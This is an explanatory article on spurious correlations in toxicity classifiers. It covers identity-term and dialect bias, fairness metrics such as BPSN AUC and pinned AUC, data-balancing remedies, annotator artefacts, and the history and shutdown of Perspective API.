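# Spurious correlations in toxicity classifiers, and how annotator-specific artefacts are separated from the core signal

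## What a spurious feature is and how reliance on it is measured

Toxicity classifiers are machine-learning models that estimate whether text is rude, abusive or hateful. News sites and social networks use the scores to hide comments or send them to a human moderator, and AI developers use them to filter training data. A classifier learns from comments that people have labelled, and it can pick up anything in the text that predicts those labels, including things that have nothing to do with abuse. For example, it may flag the harmless sentence "My brother is gay" if the word "gay" appeared mostly in insults in its training data.

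Commercial services still made this kind of mistake in 2024. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five of them, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. In one test they replaced the word for a dominant group with the word for a marginalised one and compared the scores. When the new word referred to gay people, the hate-speech score rose by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Providers change these systems over time, so the figure describes 2024 only.)

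*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan et al., 2019) defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable content that would drive someone out of a conversation. Other datasets word the definition differently, and each dataset's labelling instructions determine what counts as toxic. A core feature is a property of the text that makes the label correct, such as an insult aimed at someone. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data without making it correct. The usual example is the mere mention of a social group by an identity term such as "gay", "Muslim" or "black".

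An annotation artefact is a pattern that got into a dataset through the way people collected or labelled it. The best-known example is from SNLI, a dataset unrelated to toxicity, for which crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote others that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) recounts that "cat" and "sleeping" appeared in the contradictions so often that either word predicts a contradiction. An artefact is annotator-specific if it comes from one annotator, or one kind of annotator, and would change if other people labelled the same data.

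### A dataset of 10,000 comments

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic. The word "gay" occurs in 200 comments, and 110 of those are toxic. The toxicity rate is 10% overall and 55% among comments containing the word. The odds of toxicity are 110 to 90 with the word and 890 to 8,910 without it, an odds ratio of about 12.

A classifier that flagged every comment containing "gay" and got everything else right would make 90 mistakes, for an average accuracy of 99.1%. All 90 would be on harmless comments that mention gay people.

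| Group | Comments | Flags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, with "gay" | 110 | 110 | 100% |
| Non-toxic, with "gay" | 90 | 90 | 0% |
| Toxic, without "gay" | 890 | 890 | 100% |
| Non-toxic, without "gay" | 8,910 | 0 | 100% |

Each row is a group, meaning the examples that share a label and an attribute. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any row, here 0%. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier flags as toxic. It is 1% (90 of 9,000) over the whole dataset and 100% (90 of 90) among comments that contain the word.

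Ordinary training takes no account of the rows. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it picks the classifier $f$ with the lowest average loss $L(f)$ over all $n$ training examples:

$$L(f) = \frac{\ell_1(f) + \ell_2(f) + \dots + \ell_n(f)}{n}$$

Here $\ell_i(f)$ measures how far the output of $f$ for comment $i$ is from that comment's label. The harmless mentions make up 0.9% of that average. A rival classifier that ignores the word "gay" and makes random mistakes on 2% of the comments in every row would have a worst-group accuracy of 98%. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, ERM would still reject it, because 2% is more than 0.9%. Minimising the loss of the worst row would select the rival instead.

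### Measures that do not need a threshold

Accuracy and false positive rates depend on the score above which a site flags a comment, and the services usually leave that threshold to the customer. Borkan and colleagues therefore built measures on the AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly drawn non-toxic one. They compute it in three ways for each identity group:

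- within the comments that mention the group (subgroup AUC);
- between non-toxic comments that mention the group and toxic comments that do not (BPSN AUC, for "background positive, subgroup negative"), where a low value points to false positives;
- between toxic comments that mention the group and non-toxic comments that do not (BNSP AUC), where a low value points to false negatives.

If the classifier in the table scores 1 for every comment it flags and 0 for the rest, and ties count as half, its overall AUC is 0.995 and its BNSP AUC is a perfect 1. Its BPSN AUC is 0.5, the value expected from random scoring. None of these metrics detects a shift in scores too small to put a harmless comment above a toxic one, so Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap, which compares harmless comments that mention the group with harmless comments that do not. The gap is zero when neither set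 tends to score higher than the other.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, write the ideal as an equation. For any two values $b$ and $b'$ of the spurious feature $X_{sp}$,

$$P(f(X) \mid X_{sp}=b, Y) = P(f(X) \mid X_{sp}=b', Y).$$

The classifier's output should follow the same distribution for comments with the same label $Y$, whether or not they contain the spurious feature. In the table, the classifier flags 100% of the non-toxic comments that contain "gay" and 0% of those that don't.

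These measures all compare different comments, so they can show that something is wrong with a group's scores but not which word is responsible. A counterfactual edit tests a feature more directly by changing only that feature, keeping the correct label the same, and checking whether the score moves. Hartmann and colleagues used both approaches, and the results did not always agree. On ToxiGen, a set of partly machine-written sentences, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, of which only 200 were hateful. Because the service had extreme false positive rates, they expected a large jump in score when they swapped in words for Muslims, but found none. They suspect that neighbouring words such as "Islam" caused the errors, but leave the question open. Swapping works only in sentences where the two words are interchangeable, which is why most of their pairs (25,738,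 against 9,190 from real posts) came from short artificial templates.

### How the link gets into the data

A classifier can learn "gay" or "Muslim" as a cue only if the data link the word to the label. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three mechanisms. They reproduce the first two by planting cues in texts and the third by choosing which examples to keep. In toxicity data they might look like this:

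- The label generates the cue (label → cue). A dataset builder asks workers to write hateful sentences, and the workers keep reaching for the same stock phrase.
- A common cause produces both (label ← cause → cue). After a terrorist attack, commenters mention Muslims more often and also insult one another more.
- Selection ties them together (label → selection ← cue). A team searches for abusive posts about Muslims, then fills the harmless half of its dataset with random posts, few of which mention any religion. Whether a post gets in depends on its label and its topic together, so the two correlate in the dataset even if they do not on the site.

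The remedy depends on what produced the link. A fairer sample would fix the dataset of the team that searched for abuse, but even a perfectly fair sample of the site in the week after the attack would contain the link.

It also helps to know whether the link came from the choice of texts, the people who labelled them or the people who wrote them. Borkan and colleagues list the same three sources. In HateXplain, a widely used set of social-media posts, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of sentences with neutral identity terms were labelled as hate speech, though that figure alone does not show whether the collectors or the labellers were responsible. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset of tweets, 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones came from a single author, so a classifier can do well on it by recognising one person's topics and phrasing.

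In the example of 10,000 comments, suppose one annotator marks every comment containing the word "gay" as toxic, and this habit accounts for 40 of the 110 toxic labels on such comments. Every other annotator would pass those 40 comments. Correcting the 40 labels leaves 70 of the 200 mentions toxic, or 35%, and lowers the odds ratio from about 12 to about 5. The 40 labels are an annotator-specific artefact, and the rest of the association came from the texts.

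The habit does more damage if the same annotator also labels the test data, because models learn their annotators' habits and the resulting errors are then scored as correct. The classifier that flags every mention makes 130 mistakes, but the original labels count 40 of them as correct. Every metric above has this problem. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics assume reliable labels, and they tried to limit the risk by using artificial sentences of known toxicity and many ratings per comment. Finding the 40 wrong labels requires disaggregated labels, which record each annotator's choice instead of a single majority verdict.

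### Why training settles on the easier cue

A logistic regression fitted to the 10,000 comments, with the presence of "gay" as its only input, gives the word a weight of about 2.5, the logarithm of the odds ratio. It predicts a 55% chance of toxicity for every comment that contains the word, so with a threshold of 50% it flags all 200.

A classifier with access to the whole comment could do without that weight, because the insult itself explains the label. But insults take many forms and depend on who is addressing whom, while the word is always the same three letters. Early in training, it is therefore easier to reduce the average loss by relying on the word, and the 90 comments that contradict it add little to that loss. Borkan and colleagues write that, without constraints, these systems often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels.

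In experiments posted on a research forum without peer review, researchers tried to measure how easily a model picks up each cue. They trained a small language model to sort passages in which two properties always went together, for instance Spanish computer code against English prose. When they then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted by language. Across 663 pairings of 37 properties, they gave each property a single "feature strength", similar to a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicted which property the model would follow in 92% of the pairings they had left out of the fit. Language and odd spelling were strong features, while whether a passage gave harmful advice was among the weakest.

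This evidence is at best suggestive for toxicity, because harmful advice differs from abuse, a language model wrote most of the passages, and the author thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong. When the experimenters added counterexamples to the training data, the effect depended on how many they added rather than on their share of the data. If this result holds up, it bears on the 90 harmless mentions.

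### The dispute over the word "spurious"

Almost everyone would agree that "gay" is a spurious cue for toxicity. People agree less on why, and the reason matters when judging whether other words are spurious.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in language understanding no single word should carry information about the label. For example, "amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but a competent reader judges the whole sentence, knowing that the word can be negated or sarcastic. Formally, $p(y \mid x_i)$ should be uniform over the labels for every word $x_i$, so 0.5 when there are two labels. They model departures from this with a biased collector who, whenever a word comes with the unexpected label, discards the example with probability $r$. A fraction $1/(2-r)$ of the remaining examples with that word then have the expected label. Collecting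 more data this way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

The 50% standard needs adjusting for toxicity data because toxic comments are rare. Under that standard, "gay" at 55% would look almost clean, and a neutral word like "Tuesday" at 10% would look like a serious artefact. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) restates the condition as independence, which means that the toxicity rate for each word should match the overall rate. When the overall rate of 10% replaces 50% in the test statistic of Gardner and colleagues, "gay" is $(0.55-0.10)/\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90/200}$, or about 21, standard errors above its expected rate.

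Eisenstein's main point is that independence differs from counterfactual invariance, the causal requirement that changing a word should not change the label. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. Then "pizza" predicts a good review, although replacing it with "sushi" would not turn any particular review into a bad one. A word can also affect the label without predicting it. Suppose half of the good reviews read "is delicious" and half "isn't disappointing", while half of the bad ones read "is disappointing" and half "isn't delicious". No single word then predicts the label, yet changing either part of the phrase reverses the meaning. Eisenstein would focus dataset cleaning on words that predict the label even though changing them does not change it. "Gay" in "My brother is gay" is such a word.

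The two standards can disagree about a slur. Gardner and colleagues count its correlation with toxicity as spurious, because it is a single word that predicts toxicity. In the dataset above, meeting their independence condition would take nine harmless comments with the slur for every toxic one, a ratio unlikely to occur on any real website. Under the invariance standard, the slur in "You are a ..." is a core feature, because replacing it with "plumber" makes the comment harmless. But in "He called me a ... and I reported him", the same edit changes nothing, because the comment was already harmless.

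Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to describe this, using two probabilities that they average over contexts. $Y(\cdot)$ stands for the label that an example would have after an edit to the word $X_i$:

$$PN = p\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i, Y = y\big)$$

$$PS = p\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i, Y \neq y\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a toxic comment containing a given word would stop being toxic if the word were different. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that putting the word into a harmless comment would make it toxic. "Gay" should have a low PN and a low PS. A slur should have a high PN but a PS below 1, since people also quote slurs, object to them and reclaim them. Joshi and colleagues argue, against Gardner and colleagues, that a model ought to depend on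 such a word, as long as it also uses the context. In their experiments on other language tasks, erasing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation hurt its performance significantly.

Existing classifiers often label text toxic just because it contains a slur. *SLAyiNG* (2025) is a dataset of queer slang in which every example is harmless. A hate-speech filter trained on Jigsaw's comments flagged 7.81% of it, and a version of HateBERT tuned for implicit hate flagged 31.16%. Examples with reclaimed slurs were among those both models flagged most often.

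It would be odd to respond to this by balancing the data until the slur no longer predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that a model can still exploit pairs of words in a dataset balanced for every single word, and that balancing every combination leaves the model nothing to learn. They also argue that readers need a fallback meaning when the context is missing. For a comment that contains only a slur, "probably abusive" seems a reasonable fallback.

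Some of the disagreement is about purpose. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, reviewed 200 papers and found four different reasons for calling a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm. A correlation can meet some of these criteria and not others. If abuse on a site keeps targeting gay people, "gay" will still predict toxicity in next month's comments, but it will remain an irrelevant and harmful cue. Gardner and colleagues grant that exploiting "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants accurate sentiment scores, but their aim is to test linguistic competence. For a moderation tool, the invariance standard seems the better guide, with slurs as necessary features that need context. Applying it requires more than label counts, because "gay" and a slur both fail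 the independence test in the same direction, and only someone who knows how people use the two words can tell them apart. Eisenstein similarly concludes that, for language data in general, "spurious" has no meaningful definition without such domain knowledge.

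## Identity terms in Wikipedia comments and Perspective API

Perspective API is a free service that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1 for any comment a website sends it. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has run it since 2017. Early classifiers that Jigsaw's researchers trained on Wikipedia comments gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced these errors to the training data and tried to remove them by adding more text.

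### Where the comments came from

Wikipedia's volunteer editors discuss articles on talk pages. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) gathered 63 million talk page comments and paid crowdworkers to check some of them for personal attacks. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks, which is very few to train a classifier on. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking the five comments around each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. In the combined sample, 11.7% of comments were attacks, and over 97% of those attacks came from the blocked users.

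At least ten crowdworkers judged each comment, and they often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.45.

The toxicity labels were collected in a similar way. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, about 5,000 crowdworkers rated some 160,000 talk-page comments. The dataset's download page, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, refers readers to a research paper for the collection method. Dixon and colleagues, who cite Wulczyn and colleagues for the data, trained on 127,820 comments and held back 31,866 for testing, 9.6% of them toxic.

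They then counted identity terms. The last column below is approximate because it is calculated from their rounded figures and assumes that the toxic share of the training comments was also 9.6%.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied toxicity rate of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
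| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

Wulczyn and colleagues' sampling probably explains much of the 58% figure. Suppose "gay" still appeared in the same share of toxic comments and the same share of harmless ones, but only 1% of all comments were toxic, roughly the rate of attacks in the random sample. About 11% of the comments containing the word would then be toxic. With a 50% threshold, a classifier that used only this word would flag every comment containing it if 58% of them were toxic, but none if 11% were.

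The odds ratio is about 13 in both cases, so collecting extra toxic comments doesn't by itself create the link between word and label. It makes the word alone sufficient for a flag. (The blocked users may also have used "gay" as an insult more than other people did, which would strengthen the link itself. The published figures don't separate the two effects.)

The same figures imply that the whole training set contained only about 270 harmless comments with "gay". Dixon and colleagues argue that their network could have learned to use the context, but that with so few examples it could keep training error low without doing so.

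### Adding harmless mentions

Their remedy was to supply the missing examples:

1. They wrote a list of 51 identity terms by hand and looked for those that were more common in toxic comments than in comments overall.
2. They sorted the comments by length. Toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length, so long harmless texts might have done little for short comments.
3. For the terms with the largest imbalances, they worked out how many harmless texts each length group needed to bring the term's toxicity rate down to that of the whole dataset.
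4. They took these texts from Wikipedia articles, on the assumption that published articles are not toxic. They checked 1,000 texts and confirmed 99.5% of them as harmless.
5. They trained the same kind of network again on the enlarged dataset.

If $T$ toxic comments contain a term, $N$ comments contain it in all, and the overall toxicity rate is $p$, the third step requires

$$\frac{T}{p} - N$$

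new texts. For "gay", the figures above give $T \approx 368$ and $N \approx 639$, and so about 3,200 texts. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 for all terms together, or 3.6% of the original training set.

To test whether any extra text would have helped, they also trained a control model with 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles. They trained each of the three models ten times and tested them on the held-back comments and on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. They made these sentences by inserting each identity term into templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]".

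| | Original data | Harmless mentions added | Random text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, real comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC, templates | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.1 | 52.9 | 77.7 |
| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.7 | 30.7 | 36.9 |
| Equality difference, pinned AUC | 6.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 |

An equality difference adds up, over all terms, how far each term's value lies from the overall value. For false positives it is

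$$\sum_{t} |FPR - FPR_t|,$$

where $FPR_t$ is the false positive rate on template sentences with the term $t$. No single model could reach 74 on a list of about 50 terms, so the figures presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the false positive rate for a typical term was about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before the remedy and 11 points after it.

That is a real improvement, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments. The control model did slightly worse than the original, so the harmless mentions must be responsible. But more than two thirds of the disparity remained. The test was also favourable to the model, because the identity term in a template has no bearing on the label and most of the sentences are much simpler than what people write in an argument. The new texts came from encyclopaedia articles, so a network could learn that "gay" is harmless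 in encyclopaedic prose and still treat it as a sign of toxicity in a heated discussion. The templates provide little evidence about whether this happens.

### Pinned AUC and the measures that replaced it

The last row of the table uses a measure that Dixon and colleagues invented after noticing that computing the AUC separately for each identity group can miss bias between groups. In their made-up example, a classifier scores comments with the word "short" much higher than comments with "tall" or "average", whether or not they are toxic. Within each group the toxic comments still score higher than the harmless ones, so each group has an AUC of 0.93. The AUC over all the comments is only 0.79, but that figure doesn't show which group's scores are too high.

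Pinned AUC is the AUC computed on a mixture of one group's comments and an equally large sample of all comments. It is 0.84 for "tall" and "average" but 0.79 for "short", so "short" is the group with the problem.

Two years later the team published a correction. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, showed that the measure is a weighted average of four AUCs:

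$$pAUC = w_1 A_{background} + w_2 A_{subgroup} + w_3 A_{BNSP} + w_4 A_{BPSN}$$

Each weight is the share of toxic–harmless pairs of that type in the mixture. The weights therefore depend on how many of the group's comments are toxic, not on the classifier.

Suppose a classifier gives every harmless comment 0.1 and every toxic comment 0.6 when the word "gay" is absent, and 0.7 and 0.9 when it is present. The subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are both 1, but the BPSN AUC is 0 because every harmless comment with the word scores higher than every toxic comment without it. Both average equality gaps are 0.5, their maximum.

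Now mix 100 comments that contain the word with 100 that do not, half of the latter toxic, and vary only the share of toxic comments among the first hundred:

| Toxic share of comments with "gay" | Pinned AUC | BPSN AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0 |

The classifier makes the same mistakes in each row. Pinned AUC is highest in the last row, where there are few harmless mentions to get wrong. This is a weakness in a measure of identity-term bias, because words that occur mostly in abuse are the ones a classifier is likely to learn as cues for toxicity.

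The researchers confirmed the effect on Perspective's first toxicity model. They randomly deleted half of the non-toxic template sentences containing "gay" and repeated this 100 times. On average, pinned AUC for the word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed. The original results of Dixon and colleagues still hold, because half of the template sentences for every term were toxic. On real comments, where the proportion of toxic comments differs between groups, pinned AUC is close to useless.

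The replacement was the set of separate measures from *Nuanced Metrics*. Borkan and colleagues used them to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, whose training data included the added harmless text. On the templates, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay", from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". However, the average equality gap for harmless sentences with "gay" fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. The sixth model scored harmless sentences with "gay" above fewer toxic sentences than the first had, but still above almost all other harmless ones.

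Borkan and colleagues also tested both models on 1.8 million real comments from news sites that used the Civil Comments platform. Raters had labelled the identities mentioned in 450,000 of the comments, so the test included phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a search for "gay" would miss. Of the comments that mentioned homosexuality, 28% were toxic, compared with 8% overall.

The new model did better than the old one on most groups in comments under 100 characters, where the bias had been worst and where Jigsaw had added most of the text. Scores did not improve for comments that mentioned black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no text. Results over comments of all lengths changed little. There was no control model this time, but the gains appeared mostly where Jigsaw had added text, which is good evidence that adding text reduces bias but has little effect beyond the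 groups and comment lengths it covers.

### The limits of a term list

This method can protect only the words that someone has thought to list. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) gives an example that no list of identity terms would cover, in which "I hate Justin Timberlake" received a toxicity score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" received 0.69. Dixon and colleagues hoped to find the affected terms automatically, or to do without a list. They also saw a problem with words such as "white" and "black", which have many uses unrelated to people.

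*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) describes one attempt to train a classifier without a list of identity terms. Its evaluation, however, averages the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs over a set of these terms, so a bias against an unlisted word would still go unnoticed.

The other option is a longer list, such as TIDAL, a lexicon of 15,123 identity terms that Klu and Sethi (2023) compiled in *TIDE*. Dixon and colleagues used about 50. The difference in distinct terms is smaller, because 10,090 of TIDAL's entries combine a term with a noun for a person, as in "trans folks". Coverage is also uneven, with 13,762 entries for race, nationality or ethnicity, 1,046 for sexuality or gender, and 355 for religion. TIDAL has no categories for age or disability, although Dixon and colleagues' list included "elderly" and "deaf".

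Klu and Sethi repeated the balancing experiment on Civil Comments. When they used TIDAL instead of the old list to find harmless Wikipedia text, toxicity rates and the classifier's performance became more even across groups, but overall performance was lower. They got the best results, both overall and in evenness across groups, by generating new examples in which they swapped identity terms for very different ones. They tested the classifiers on template sentences, so the doubts about Dixon and colleagues' test also apply here.

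More terms also mean more false matches. To handle ambiguous words like "black", Klu and Sethi tried a filter that kept a term only if it seemed to describe a person. For race, nationality and ethnicity, the filter reduced false matches from 4,079 to 2,764 but raised missed mentions from 32 to 586. They concluded that plain word matching was the most practical choice.

Adding harmless texts for a list of identity terms does not correct wrong labels, however long the list is. In the example of 10,000 comments, 900 new harmless texts with "gay" would bring the word's toxicity rate down from 55% to the overall rate of 10%, but the 40 comments that one annotator had wrongly marked as toxic would keep that label. Relabelling those comments would fix the error directly.

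Separating annotator-specific artefacts from the core signal requires knowing who disagreed with whom, and the most popular version of the Wikipedia data doesn't include this. That version was released for a public competition, and its labels record only whether a majority of annotators called a comment toxic, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. In earlier work on personal attacks, Wulczyn and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on the majority label and another on the share of annotators who saw an attack, so that a comment with seven votes out of ten counted as 70% attack. The second set was better even at predicting the majority label, with the AUC rising from 0.959 to 0.966 for the best type of classifier.

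Klu and Sethi showed some of their annotators which words in a comment referred to an identity and whether those words could be pejorative. Agreement on toxicity rose by 14%, but Klu and Sethi warn that such hints may bias the labels. Annotators who all follow the same hint will agree even if the hint is wrong.

### The end of Perspective API

Perspective came to be used well beyond news sites. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and identifies 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 29 used it to filter training data for language models. The other 18 critiqued it.

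Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and says it will not provide direct help with migration. The problem of identity terms will remain after the shutdown, since the 2024 tests showed that other commercial moderation tools have it too.

Past bias measurements are hard to use mainly because Jigsaw retrained the model without a public changelog and gave users no way to stay on a fixed version. In a 2023 study cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of Perspective to rescore a set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on one benchmark also changed.

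Measurements of Perspective's bias must also depend on the model version. The BPSN AUC for "gay" rose from 0.57 in the first model to 0.84 in the sixth, and Borkan and colleagues could attribute the difference to the model because they knew which versions they had. Two outside teams that tested the service a year apart could get results that differ as much and wrongly attribute the difference to their test sentences. A published figure for Perspective's bias is therefore best read as a figure for the date of the query, and many papers will be hard to compare.

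Outside researchers also could not determine the cause of a bias in the live service. The public dataset *Wikipedia Talk Labels* includes some demographic data about its crowdworkers, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data for Perspective itself or where all of those data came from. They conclude that researchers could measure the disparities but could not tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts were responsible. The instructions are a plausible cause, because Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave, whereas annotators could apply the label if either condition held.

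Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve some of the record. The archive contains scores and identifiers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets. With both, they can still compute subgroup AUCs for the archived snapshot. They will not be able to test whether changing a word changes the score, because nobody will be able to score new sentences with Perspective.

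The training data will remain in use after Perspective API shuts down. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most used open alternative, was trained on comments from Jigsaw's three public competitions, the first of which used the Wikipedia comments.

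## African American English and the annotators who labelled it

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Millions of people in the United States speak it, including many but not all African Americans and some people who are not African American. In AAE, "his ass" can simply mean "him". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

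Annotators may have labelled harmless sentences in African American English as toxic. Adding harmless texts to the training data, as Dixon and colleagues did for identity terms, cannot correct those labels.

### Inferring dialect from words and neighbourhoods

Datasets of tweets do not record the author's dialect. Most of the research on AAE and toxicity estimates it with a model from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, who built it as follows:

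1. They took 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million users sent from known locations in the United States in 2013.
2. They looked up the racial and ethnic make-up of the census area each tweet came from, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the figures for each user.
3. They fitted a statistical model with four vocabularies, one each for African American, white, Hispanic and Asian areas. The model treats every tweet as a mixture of the four and expects the mixture to resemble the author's neighbourhood, unless the words point elsewhere.
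4. They used the share of a tweet's words that the model assigns to the African American vocabulary as the probability that the tweet is in AAE.

The model learned real features of the dialect. Linguists had already described 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", and 30 of them were at least as likely in the model's African American vocabulary as in its other vocabularies. The construction in "I be tripping" was about 12 times as common among users the model aligned with AAE as among those it aligned with white speakers.

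### Dialect in the labels and in the errors

Sap and colleagues applied this model to two widely used datasets, Davidson (24,783 tweets) and Founta (99,996 tweets). The probability that a tweet was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in Davidson and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in Founta. They then trained a neural network on each dataset and compared its errors by dialect.

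| Dialect of the tweets | Davidson: accuracy | Davidson: wrongly called offensive | Founta: accuracy | Founta: wrongly called abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% | 82.7% | 4.5% |

The Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English, even though it flagged nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets. Presumably most AAE tweets in that dataset were labelled "offensive", so a classifier could score well by flagging almost all of them. Besides flagging inoffensive tweets, the Founta classifier missed 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as hateful, abusive or spam, but only 4.2% of such tweets in AAE.

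Both classifiers showed the same bias on other tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. This comparison needs no toxicity labels, but Sap and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes tweets are, on average, equally toxic in both dialects.

These results do not show that the annotators were at fault. The Davidson dataset started from a search for tweets containing any of 1,000 terms from a hate speech database. If AAE tweets got into the dataset mainly because they contained one of those terms, dialect and label would correlate even if the annotators made no mistakes.

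### How good a proxy is inferred dialect?

Blodgett and colleagues call their neighbourhood figures a "rough proxy" for an author's likely demographics. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) explains that a tweet in their corpus can get a high AAE score because of where its author lives or because of its words. *How AI Fails* (2025) includes a sample from the corpus in which the tweet "Roll Tide Roll!!!", a college football cheer, scores 97.5% for white-aligned English. Across tweets by people who had reported their race, the AAE probability correlated at only 0.21 with the author being African American.

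Random errors of this kind would mostly make the measured gap between the dialects smaller than the real one. Systematic errors are more worrying. The model associates spellings such as "axx" and "bxtch" with AAE, and annotators tend to mark swearing as abusive. Someone who writes "bxtch" may therefore be classed as both an AAE speaker and abusive, and part of the correlation would reflect swearing rather than dialect.

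Sap and colleagues tested for this by removing the tweets that contained a given word and recomputing the correlations, one word at a time. Nearly all the correlations held. The exception was the label "hateful" in the Founta data, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.141 to 0.047 without the tweets containing the in-group spelling of the N-word. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) compared tweets that shared a keyword, using classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets, and found that the bias usually shrank but persisted. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, controlled for grammar, types of word and meaning, and still found a bias against AAE in most models, including on transcripts of spoken interviews.

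Classifiers also rated tweets by authors who had reported being African American as offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors, a comparison that does not rely on inferred dialect. So the bias is probably real, but some of what these studies measure as dialect bias is a bias against swearing.

### What annotators did when they knew the dialect

To find out whether the annotators were responsible, Sap and colleagues kept the tweets the same and changed what annotators knew about them. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, balanced by dialect and label, and collected five judgements of each tweet under each of three conditions. A control group of 110 crowdworkers saw only the text. A second group of 143 also saw the dialect that the model had inferred, and a third group of 81 saw the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. Workers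 said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. These are the shares who answered "yes" for AAE tweets:

| What the workers saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered the ratings for "offensive to anyone", but only information about race significantly lowered those for "offensive to you". The tweets were identical, so the choice of texts cannot explain the lower ratings. At least some of the original labels therefore depended on the annotators lacking this information.

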